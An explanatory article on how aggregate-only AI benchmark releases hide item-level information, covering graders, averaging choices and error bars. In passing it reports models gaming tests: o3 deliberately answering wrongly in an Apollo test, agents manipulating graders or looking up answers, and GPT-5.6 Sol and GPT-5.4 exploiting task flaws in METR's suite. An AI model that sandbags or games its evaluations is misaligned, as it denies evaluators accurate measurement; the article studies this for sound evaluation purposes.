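# Aggregate-Only Benchmark Results: What Totals, Category Breakdowns and Trend Lines Show and Hide

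## What an aggregate-only release contains

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring method, that developers and researchers use to measure what AI systems can do and compare them. Running a language model through a benchmark produces hundreds or thousands of answers, but the tester usually publishes only a summary. This may include a percentage for the whole test, percentages for its parts, or a chart of how scores have risen with newer models. A publication that gives only such summaries, with no results for individual questions, is an aggregate-only release. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents on long tasks, noted in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that most publicly available scores are overall percentages for a whole benchmark.

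### From one prompt to a published chart

Suppose a company writes a benchmark of 500 short questions: 200 in arithmetic, 150 in reading comprehension, 100 in science and 50 in law. Each question is an item, though on other benchmarks an item may be a task that takes hours, such as fixing a bug in a large program. Item 137 is "What do two adults and three children pay for a train journey if an adult ticket costs 18 euros and a child pays half?"

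A program called the harness sends each item to the model with some instructions, gives the model any tools it may use, and records the model's reply, called the raw response. For item 137, the model writes that the adults pay 36 euros and the children 27, so the family pays 63 euros. A grader then turns the response into a score. Graders can be people, other models or simple rules. This company uses a rule that finds the line beginning with "Answer:", compares the number on it with 63, and awards 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. The model did the sum correctly but left out the line, so it scores 0. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs and tracks many benchmarks, similarly gives no points for a wrongly formatted answer on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

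The harness affects the score too. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects, Meta's early model LLaMA 65B scores 63.7 under one common harness and 48.8 under another. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which proposes a shared file format for evaluation results, treats both figures as valid records, each listing its harness. The format also accepts a record without a harness, but issues a warning and marks the field as absent.

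The model scored 160 points in arithmetic, 120 in reading, 60 in science and 20 in law. Its aggregate score is 360 out of 500, or 72%, and its category scores are 80%, 80%, 60% and 40%. Two earlier versions scored 58% and 66%, so the company plots all three totals against their release dates and draws a trend line through them. The model's zero on item 137 is one of the 140 zeros included in the latest total.

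### How much publishers release

If a company publishes only the total, 72%, readers can work out that the model missed 140 items, but not which ones. Epoch AI's results for FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely difficult mathematics problems, come close to this. Epoch publishes each model's score and the code that defines the test, but its viewer shows the models' work on only ten public questions. For the other problems, Epoch reports only the percentage and its margin of error.

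Adding categories narrows the search a little, so the failure on item 137 is now one of 40 in arithmetic. A current example is AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. It tests whether chat systems give harmful answers in twelve categories of hazard. The official test uses 12,000 private prompts. According to the MLCommons results pages, a set of evaluator models decides which responses break the rules, and MLCommons then publishes one grade overall and one for each hazard. It lists these grades and a separate set of practice prompts as public, but not the responses. The grades are also coarse. "Good" covers any system with between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating responses as a reference system, so one system can have almost three times as many as another with the same grade.

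Even so, a breakdown lets outsiders redo part of the analysis. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, used public scores to rank 54 models by their average across ten test scenarios, and again by their score on their weakest scenario. The two top-five lists had no model in common, which outsiders could not have discovered from the averages alone.

The next step is to publish the score on every item while keeping the text private. For the invented benchmark, this would be a table of 500 rows in which readers could see a 0 in row 137 but couldn't find out why. METR does something similar with its time horizons, which measure how long a task, in human working time, an AI agent can complete. The chart in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows an agent's success rate on each task, and METR links to the underlying data and analysis code, though some of the tasks are private.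 The website *Autonomy frontier tracker* has built its own charts from METR's file of individual runs. According to the site, a new model's headline figure can appear before its run data do.

METR's own method shows how much item scores add. It assumes that an agent's probability of success, p, falls as the time t that a human expert needs for the task rises, along a logistic curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

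Here h is the time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR can estimate both from scores on individual tasks, but not from an overall percentage alone. For benchmarks that publish only an overall percentage, METR therefore had to assume β was roughly 0.6, the average from its own tasks. At that value, the odds of failure multiply by about 1.8 each time task length doubles. If the true β for another benchmark differs, the estimated horizon can be wrong, and readers can't detect the error from the total.

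Scores from repeated runs also show whether a model with a middling average is inconsistent on every task or only on some. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Its average would also be near one half if it had a 50% chance of success on every task.

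Once the publisher releases items and raw responses, anyone can look up item 137, read "63 euros", and see that the 0 is undeserved. The best-known release of this kind is HELM (*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*), a testing framework and set of leaderboards from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). Readers can view individual prompts and responses in its web interface. The complete results are also free to download without an account, according to Stanford CRFM's *Downloading Raw Results*, although most of its projects take up a few hundred gigabytes and the oldest leaderboard, Classic, takes up more than five terabytes. Other researchers use these results; Stanford AIMS's *AIR-Bench 2024*, for example, assembles HELM's published grades on a test of risky requests into a grid of 7,723 items by 66 models.

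HELM, the most open large collection of benchmark results, went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, the code and leaderboards will stay available, but no new evaluations will be added to the leaderboards, so the results will fall further behind current models.

A full log also includes the instructions, any tool calls and their results, and the grading. For item 137, it would show that the grader had searched for an "Answer:" line and found none, and whether the instructions required one. Epoch AI publishes full logs for GPQA Diamond in a viewer that shows every exchange with the model, how each answer was scored and how many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) the model used. It presents these question-by-question records as a main feature of its hub. A log may add little to the response for a short question, but when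 an agent has worked for hours with a dozen tools, the final output may be the least informative part of the record.

### Re-running a result and reading it

There are two ways to check a published score. A result is reproducible if someone else can rerun the evaluation and get the same score, and inspectable if they can read what the model did and judge whether it deserved the score. The literature often does not distinguish between the two. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas et al., 2025), for example, uses the heading "reproducibility" for any gap in reported methods that stops people from reproducing results or independently verifying them.

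Outsiders can often either rerun a test or read the original responses, but not both. Epoch AI publishes its code for MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, but withholds the logs because of copyright discussions. An outsider with access to the same model can repeat the test but cannot read the answers behind Epoch's own figure. HELM keeps its old responses on its server, but once a company retires a model, nobody can run it again. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available (METR, 2026).

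Repeating a run does not catch every error, either. Mai, Taleb and Elhagry (2025) introduced a leaderboard for Arabic-language tests in *HELM Arabic*. In June 2026 they added a correction because a bug had left the accompanying passage out of the prompts for certain questions about a text. Re-running that version with the same software would have repeated the mistake and confirmed the scores, but someone reading the published prompts could have seen that passages were missing. The corrected scores differed only slightly from the originals.

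### The case against aggregates, as Burnell and colleagues put it

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023), a short policy article in *Science*, is the standard early statement of the problem and makes two complaints.

One objection to aggregate metrics is that they make it hard to predict how a system will perform in a particular situation. For example, a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. The total also depends on who is in the test. If all the faces had been light-skinned, the same program would have scored much higher. A simple average also treats every task as equally important, a choice few publishers explain. BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, gives a task about sports the same weight as one about cause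 and effect.

They also complain that researchers rarely release the item-by-item results that others would need to break down an average. Readers must then accept the figure or pay to recreate it, which gets more expensive as systems and benchmarks grow. The article reports that only 4% of papers at top AI venues published their full evaluation results. That number comes from a 2018 study by Gundersen and Kjensmo, so it predates today's language models and doesn't show current practice. Dhar and colleagues still count limited availability of results among the field's problems.

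Burnell and colleagues offer four guidelines. Researchers should break results down by the features that affect performance and explain how they combined the scores. They should build benchmarks that vary those features systematically, and label each item with its features. They should release every recorded result for every system on every item, including traces of the system's actions where these exist. They should also release information about the items, including all labels.

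Breakdowns alone would not be enough, because a publisher can only break results down by categories it has thought of. The article describes an AI system for breast cancer screening that was more accurate overall than six radiologists. Examining its errors case by case showed that it had missed several cancers that all six had found, which mattered for deciding whether to use the system alongside doctors or in place of them.

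*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) supports the first complaint. It examines Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which a judge model compares two systems' answers to each prompt and picks a winner or declares a tie. Replacing one judge, GPT-4.1, with a Gemini model moved the total by only 0.18 points on a 100-point scale but changed the outcome on 38.3% of prompts. About half of that change can be explained by the disagreement between repeated runs of GPT-4.1. The other half is a real difference between the judges that barely affects the total.

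The guideline on releasing items is more dated. Burnell and colleagues allow exceptions for privacy and practical constraints, but they do not discuss contamination, which occurs when test items or their answers get into a model's training data. If a benchmark has to stay useful through several generations of models, publishing every item can prevent that.

### What aggregates are good for

Burnell and colleagues themselves call the use of aggregates "understandable", since a single number allows quick comparison between systems. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes an influential example from 2012, when a neural network beat other programs by a wide margin on ImageNet, an image classification benchmark, and set off the boom in deep learning. People could see the advance from the overall scores without studying individual pictures.

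A total is also far less noisy than a handful of examples. If the 500 invented items are a random sample of similar questions, the standard error of a score p on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 2 percentage points for a score of 72%. For ten questions it is about 14 points, and people who post examples seldom choose them at random. *Behind Aggregate Scores* reports three runs with the same judge and instructions. The totals were 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50, even though 21.2% of the individual verdicts differed between any two runs on average, because most of the changes cancelled out. The total is therefore better evidence of which system this judge prefers overall than any one verdict, though a judge with a consistent bias would produce equally steady totals.

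Finally, publishing only aggregates helps to keep a test secret. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* explains that AILuminate hides its prompts because developers who could see them might tune their systems to the test. Epoch AI puts its logs behind a check that blocks automated programs, to keep the questions out of training data. Secrecy is a good reason to withhold the text of items and any responses that would reveal them, but a weaker reason to withhold the scores on those items. METR publishes item scores even though some of its tasks are private.

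## What is lost when a response becomes a score

A grader may reduce a response of thousands of words to a 0 or 1. Very different responses can get the same score, so readers can't work out from the score what the response was. On item 137 of the invented benchmark, the model got a 0 because it left out the "Answer:" line. It would also have got a 0 for a wrong sum, an empty reply or a refusal.

### How graders work

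The simplest grader is exact match. A program picks the answer out of the response, ignores trivial differences such as capital letters, and awards a point if the rest matches a stored answer. A right answer reached by bad reasoning therefore earns full marks. The program can also reject right answers because they are in an unexpected form, and stricter rules reject more of them. In CORE-Bench, for example, agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers. Its grader accepted too narrow a range of numbers and understated the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%, according to Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*.

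Exact match doesn't work for translation, where many answers are acceptable. In 2002, four IBM researchers introduced an alternative, BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with human reference translations. As Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* recounts, they warned that scores on single sentences would often differ from human judgments and intended BLEU for averages over many sentences.

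For code, the grader usually runs the program. In SWE-bench, a model has to fix real bugs in open-source software. According to Epoch AI, the model receives the bug report and the code as it was before the fix, then writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The grader applies the patch and runs the tests that failed before the original developers fixed the bug and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass. The patch earns its point only if it passes every test. This checks whether the code works in the situations the tests cover, but not whether anyone could read or maintain it. Tests can also require things the bug report doesn't mention. OpenAI found a SWE-bench task whose tests required a warning message in exact words that the developers had settled on in a discussion the model couldn't see, so a model could fix the bug and still almost certainly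 fail.

Human raters can recognise a correct answer in an unfamiliar form, but they disagree with one another. If the majority decides, a response that two out of three raters accept gets the same score of 1 as a response that all three accept.

A second model, called a judge, can also grade responses. It receives the item, the response and usually a reference answer or a list of criteria, then writes a verdict, often with an explanation. Judges are cheap enough to grade thousands of open-ended answers, but two judges can give different verdicts on many of the same responses, as they did on Arena-Hard. An aggregate-only release leaves out the explanations, which are often the quickest way to check whether a judge misread a response. Kirgis and colleagues recommend that logs include what the grader received, its criteria and its decision.

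### Why an item fails

In *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations by Analysing Transcripts* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, checked whether a score of 0 means that the model couldn't do the task, which is the natural reading. Its researchers gave nine models 71 cybersecurity puzzles and ten attempts at each, which produced 6,390 logs. They reported the share of puzzles that a model solved at least once in ten attempts, a measure called pass@10, or pass@k for k attempts. The newest models solved 55%.

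One older model, B4, refused to work in at least 30% of its attempts. These logs were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually typed its refusal into the tool for submitting answers, so the harness returned a message that the answer was incorrect, and the exchange continued. It used that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The grader recorded the refusals as failures. AISI concluded that it could not say whether B4 could solve the puzzles it hadn't attempted.

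Other models gave what AISI calls soft refusals. They started work, then stopped using their tools and asked the user for help, or declared the puzzle impossible. These are harder to interpret, because a model that can't solve the puzzle may do the same thing. Reading the log can rule out some explanations for a failure but may still leave more than one.

Agents also fail because they run out of time or tokens. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an AISI test of cyberattack skills in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so some of the failures at lower budgets were due to the testers' chosen limit. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that the configuration of the computers running a test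 can also change coding scores by several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between the top models on a leaderboard.

Broken or missing tools may be the most common of these problems. Kirgis and colleagues report that on many agent benchmarks, tool-use errors account for at least half of failed tasks. On one cybersecurity test, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, raised performance by 10% by installing missing Python packages. Benchmark makers can reduce such problems. Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, recalibrated its time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, and timeouts and errors fell. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and responses that exceeded the length limit, so a low score there can still have causes other than lack of skill.

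In other cases the model did well and the grader was wrong. A scoring bug in HCAST, one of the sets of tasks behind METR's time horizons, understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. Occasionally a model fails on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In a test by Apollo Research, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should therefore answer incorrectly.

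Even a grader that works correctly can give a debatable 0. Anthropic describes a simulated customer service task in which Claude Opus 4.5 handled a flight booking. The model found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the test as written. Anthropic considers the model's solution better for the customer, though the airline might prefer the expected answer.

### Why an item passes

A score of 1 is also ambiguous, because some correct answers on multiple-choice tests are guesses. A model that knows the answer to 60% of questions and guesses at random among four options on the rest will score about 70%. Readers can correct for guessing on average, but the item scores don't show which correct answers were guesses.

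Memorised answers are harder to correct for. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that human reviewers had screened. Notes from the Circus reports that, for certain tasks, every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce either the original human fix or details of the problem statement word for word. A model that recalls a fix gets the same point as one that works it out. The audit doesn't show that every pass on those tasks came from memory, since a model that has seen a solution may still be able to find it unaided.

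Agents with tools have also taken shortcuts, such as looking up answers online, returning answers prepared in advance, and interfering with the software that scores them. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, searched its own logs and found leaked solutions and agents that had gamed the grader. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had tested for this behaviour had attempted to cheat. Attempts don't always succeed, though, so readers can't infer much from that finding about how far scores are inflated.

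Kirgis and colleagues sort such cases into two groups. Scores overestimate capability when an agent looks up the answers, takes a shortcut or manipulates the test's infrastructure. They underestimate it when an agent sandbags or refuses, when something in the environment obstructs it, or when the grading is faulty. The team read hundreds of logs from public leaderboards, grouped the anomalies, and compared them with reports from METR, Apollo, AISI and CAISI. This is good evidence that each kind of error happens. It doesn't show how common each kind is, or whether the errors in a typical total push it up or down, because the researchers collected examples and didn't draw a random sample of benchmarks. Some of the paper's authors work at organisations that build tools for reading logs.

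### Faulty tasks and the airline benchmark

Kirgis and colleagues measured the size of the effect on one benchmark. τ-Bench Airline, from the software company Sierra, has 50 tasks that test whether an agent can work in customer service. The agent talks to a customer, played by another model, and has to look up and change bookings in a database while following the airline's written policy.

The usual measure is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. The researchers used k = 5. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and succeeds in c of them, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k successful attempts, divided by the number of ways to choose any k attempts:

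pass^k for one task = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Pass^5 estimates the chance that an agent succeeds on all five of five attempts at a task. With exactly five attempts, the task scores 1 if all five succeed and 0 otherwise. With eight successes in ten attempts, it scores 56/252, or 22%, because 56 of the 252 possible sets of five attempts contain only successes. The measure is deliberately strict, because a company would not want an agent that gets refunds right only most of the time. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each attempt has a pass^5 of about 33%, while its pass@5, the chance of at least one success in five attempts, is 99.97%.

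Repeated attempts also guard against luck. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that scores from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. A two- or three-point improvement from one model to the next could therefore be noise.

Kirgis and colleagues ran 13 models on the airline tasks, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They first looked for tasks where fewer than 5% of attempts succeeded and stronger agents did relatively worse than weaker ones. They then gave two judge models the logs and answer keys, asked them whether the grader should have accepted the result, and checked each task by hand. Half the tasks were faulty. In nine, the answer key contradicted the airline's own policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbade.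 In eight, the instructions to the simulated customer were ambiguous. The other eight had errors in the database or the grading.

Without these 25 tasks, average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The researchers describe performance as "under-elicited by nearly 50%", meaning that the original score was roughly half the corrected one. The wording is a little misleading, because testers normally elicit more from a model by giving it better instructions or tools, and here the agents did nothing differently. The score rose because the denominator halved while the number of successes hardly changed, going from the equivalent of 10.4 tasks out of 50 to 10 out of 25. Average pass^5 on the faulty tasks was therefore below 2%.

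Removing tasks that almost every agent fails will raise any score, even if the tasks are merely hard, so the result depends on whether the manual check was right. The check has some independent support from a team at Amazon, which had already examined the same benchmark and flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were also among the 25. Kirgis and colleagues learned of that work only after finishing their own analysis. The overlap makes it likely that the benchmark seriously understated what the agents could do, though nobody knows how they would perform on repaired versions of the tasks.

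Even the corrected score can hide differences in how models behave. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to break the airline's policy when a customer pressed it to.

### How to count a run in which the model cheated

On some tests, the most important choice is what to count as a pass. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. It counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness.

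METR makes six attempts at each task. Suppose that on a task that takes a human 16 hours, a model succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly twice and cheats twice. Its success rate is 33% if the evaluator counts the cheating runs as failures, 50% if the evaluator discards them and 67% if they count as successes. The formula from the previous section, with β set at 0.6, converts these rates into very different time horizons.

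| Treatment of cheating runs | Success rate on the invented task | Time horizon from that task alone | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 2 of 6 | about 7 hours | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Discard | 2 of 4 | 16 hours | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | 4 of 6 | about 36 hours | over 270 hours |

METR's highest estimate is at least 24 times its lowest, and all three come from the same runs. The spread is wider than in the invented case partly because METR has few very long tasks. In the January 2026 version of the suite, METR counted 31 that take a human eight hours or more. If a model cheats in all six attempts at one of them, its success rate on that task is 0%, 100% or unknown, depending on how the cheating is scored. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been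 most informative, which explains the upper limit of 11,400 hours.

None of the three treatments is clearly right. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, so it credits only legitimate solutions. This can understate a model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success instead measures how often the model can get the grader to award a point. Discarding runs with cheating works only if the model cheats about as often on tasks it could solve as on tasks it couldn't, and a model may well cheat more when it is stuck. Any cheating that METR failed to detect would inflate all three figures.

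METR did not consider any of the estimates a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. If METR had published only the 11.3-hour estimate from its usual method, readers could not have known how much the estimate depended on that method.

GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, had the same problem on a smaller scale. According to OpenAI, its time horizon was about 13 hours on a first pass through METR's tasks. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some of its successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring. OpenAI recommends that evaluators explain which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that decision.

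### Passing the tests and fixing the bug

A model can also pass a test without cheating and still produce inadequate work. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR (2026) asked whether patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests are good enough for the projects they are meant to fix. A pull request (PR) is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it. Four active maintainers, who decide on such changes in three of the benchmark's twelve projects, reviewed 296 patches for 95 issues. The patches came from five AI models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

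The maintainers did not know which patches came from AI. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them, so a rejection doesn't always mean that the code is bad. On average, the maintainers rated these patches 90% of the way to acceptable, which suggests that much of the disagreement was about finishing touches.

METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers would accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%. The adjustment reduced the average gap between the models' scores from maintainers and their higher scores on the automated tests from about 35 percentage points to about 24. METR says maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

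Some of the patches the maintainers rejected had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project, or did not fix the reported problem even though they passed its tests. The automated score counts all of these as successes. The maintainers' verdict is also a yes or no, so it hides other differences. The share of patches that maintainers accepted barely changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many more of Opus 4's patches passed the tests and fell short only on code quality.

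The tests seem to err mostly by passing patches that maintainers would reject. Maintainers also reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue. METR converted both kinds of score into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. Both figures are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are similar in length, but METR considers the large gap between them its most reliable finding from that analysis.

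The study doesn't show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions would fix many of the problems. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally use. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the figure of one half may not hold for current systems. It is still strong evidence that those models could pass the tests without satisfying a maintainer.

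### Whether the outcome is enough

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere. A shortcut that depends on a flaw in the test will usually be worthless once the flaw is gone. They are answering people who say that none of this matters much as long as the job gets done, and that finding a shortcut nobody foresaw is itself a sign of ability.

The objection is strongest where the test checks exactly what users want. If a program can verify every step of a mathematical proof, it matters little how the model found the proof. For most tasks, the grader checks a stand-in for what people want, such as a set of tests in place of working, maintainable software. METR's maintainers discovered the difference by reading the finished patches, without needing the agents' logs. The final response is therefore sometimes enough to correct a score. Logs are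 necessary when the evaluator needs to know how the model arrived at the response, as with cheating or refusals.

Benchmark makers do write better tests, which reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it changed or removed tasks that were confusing, easy to game or wrongly scored. Five months later, GPT-5.6 Sol still found enough ways to cheat that METR could not settle on a figure. Test designers have to anticipate what a new model will try, and they often learn about weaknesses by reading the previous model's logs.

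A more practical objection is that people and models make mistakes when they read logs too. In the airline study, GPT-5 flagged 35 of the 50 tasks as faulty, but the manual check confirmed only 23 of those. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, and the check confirmed 24. Both models caught nearly all the tasks the researchers considered faulty, but anyone who had relied on GPT-5 alone would also have thrown out 12 sound tasks.

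Automated readers can also miss things. AISI used a model to scan logs for refusals on ten unsolved puzzles and found hardly any from one of the newest systems. A keyword search found a warning about the developer's usage policy in 31% of that system's logs. The two checks looked for different things, but an evaluator who ran only the first would have missed a possible reason for the failures. Scanning is also expensive. AISI spent about £300 on 90 logs, and at that rate all 6,390 would have cost around £21,000. That estimate may be high, because the 90 logs were among the longest.

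Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting a particular behaviour in a log is much easier than completing the task, and that reading a few logs closely is worth more than spending the same money on extra runs. They don't test the second claim, and it probably depends on the benchmark. Their results suggest having models pick out suspicious logs and people decide what happened. METR works this way, using automated and manual searches to flag runs and several human reviewers to check them.

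People also disagree: the Kirgis and Amazon teams reached different verdicts on nine of the 50 airline tasks. But Kirgis and colleagues list both teams' verdicts for each task, so anyone who doubts the corrected score can look up those nine tasks and judge for themselves.

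## How item scores are averaged and compared

After grading, the publisher has one score per item and has to turn hundreds of them into a single figure. The most common way is the item average, which is the sum of the scores divided by the number of items:

item average = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Here s₁ is the score on the first item and n is the number of items. Some benchmarks instead take the average within each category and then average the results:

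category average = (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ) / k

Here m₁ is the average score in the first category and k is the number of categories. The item average weights every item equally, while the category average weights every category equally, however many items it contains.

### How the choice of average can change the winner

Suppose two models take a test of 500 items in three categories of very different sizes.

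| | Category 1 (400 items) | Category 2 (50 items) | Category 3 (50 items) | Item average | Category average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 50% | 50% | 82.0% | 63.3% |
| Model B | 84% | 70% | 70% | 81.2% | 74.7% |

Model A solves 410 items and model B solves 406, so A leads on the item average. B leads by 11 points on the category average because it is much better in the two small categories. In that average, one item in a small category counts as much as eight in the large one. Both averages are correct, but they weight the same three category scores differently. A leads only if the large category gets more than about 77% of the weight. It gets 80% in the item average and 33% in the category average.

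A reader with the category scores and sizes can work out both averages and try other weights. B is the better choice for work that mostly resembles category 2, whichever average the publisher prints. A reader who sees only "82.0 against 81.2" can't tell how easily different weights could change the order. The same problem arises with indices that combine several benchmarks.

Binette and Reiter (2024) argue in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* that evaluators should first define exactly what they want to estimate, as clinical trial guidelines require. The definition should cover the population of cases and how evaluators collect data, measure performance, and combine the measurements. Binette and Reiter also show that the mix of items in a language model benchmark, along dimensions nobody measured, can affect which model wins. Readers can't reweight a benchmark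 by a feature if the items aren't labeled for it, and adding more items in the same mix wouldn't help either.

If a model makes several attempts at each item, the evaluator also has to combine those attempts. An item on which the model succeeds three times out of five scores 0.6 if the evaluator takes the mean, 1 if the majority decides, 1 if a single success is enough (pass@5) and 0 if all five attempts must succeed (pass^5). *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), advises evaluators to choose the method that fits what they want to measure and to document it. It suggests mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk.

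### How precise a total is

The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary if the tester drew a new set of similar items. An item score that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score. For the invented benchmark's score of 72% on 500 items, the interval runs from 68.1% to 75.9%. Halving its width would take four times as many items.

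In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Anthropic researcher Miller (2024) applied this formula and several related methods from other sciences to language model testing. Miller recommended that publishers print the standard error and the number of questions next to each score, which few did at the time. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models was an exception, but Miller found that its method made some intervals too wide and others probably too narrow.

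Some of the intervals were too wide because Meta had used the formula above on scores that allow partial credit. If a model earns half a point on every item, its average is 50% and its scores don't vary, yet the formula gives the largest possible standard error. The right calculation uses the variance of the item scores, which readers can't get from the average.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent random draws from a larger population of similar questions. Few benchmark makers choose questions that way, so Miller asks readers to imagine such a population. The interval then accounts for chance in the selection of questions and for inconsistency in the model's answers, but not for a biased grader or a wrong answer key. For instance, a standard error on τ-Bench Airline would not have shown that half the tasks were faulty.

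The 95% interval needs a fairly large number of items too. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated benchmarks whose true scores they knew. With 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. With very few items, the method can fail completely. If a model gets 20 out of 20, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never fail.

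They recommend two alternatives, the Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian one. For 20 out of 20, both put the lower limit at about 84%. Readers can calculate either using only the number of correct answers and the number of items. For 360 out of 500, the Wilson interval moves each end by less than 0.2 points, so the objection matters mostly for short tests and small categories. AIME, a mathematics competition that developers often use as a benchmark, has only 15 problems per paper.

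### Related items

Items often come in groups. A reading test may ask five questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all five wrong. Those five answers contain less information than five answers about different passages, so the usual formula makes the total look more precise than it is. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds a term for items in the same group:

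SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here s̄ is the overall average, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different items in the same group. If a model tends to get both items in a pair right or both wrong, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If the items are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

Suppose the 150 reading questions in the invented benchmark come from 30 passages, and the model scores 80% on them. The usual formula gives a standard error of 3.3 points. In the extreme case, where the model gets either every question on a passage right or every one wrong, the test effectively has only 30 items, and the standard error is 7.3 points.

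Miller used Anthropic models to measure how much the standard error changes when it accounts for groups of related questions. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 for the usual one. The questions therefore gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which translates 250 mathematics problems into several languages, the standard error nearly doubled. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only a tenth. A reader who knows that a benchmark contains groups of related questions can suspect that the published interval is too narrow, but needs the item scores to correct it.

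### Repeated runs

Running a test several times reduces only part of the uncertainty. Some of the variation in scores exists because the model finds some items harder than others, and the rest because it is inconsistent on the same item. With K attempts at each item, the standard error is:

SE = √((V_between + V_within / K) / n)

V_between is the variance in the model's chance of success from item to item, and V_within is the variance of its scores on a single item, averaged across items. Extra attempts at each item shrink only V_within.

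In Miller's worked example, the model's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items, which makes V_between 1/12 and V_within 1/6. With 500 such items, the standard error is 2.2 points with one attempt per item and 1.4 with ten. More attempts could not bring it below 1.3. An evaluator who treated all 5,000 answers from the ten attempts as independent would report 0.7, half the correct figure.

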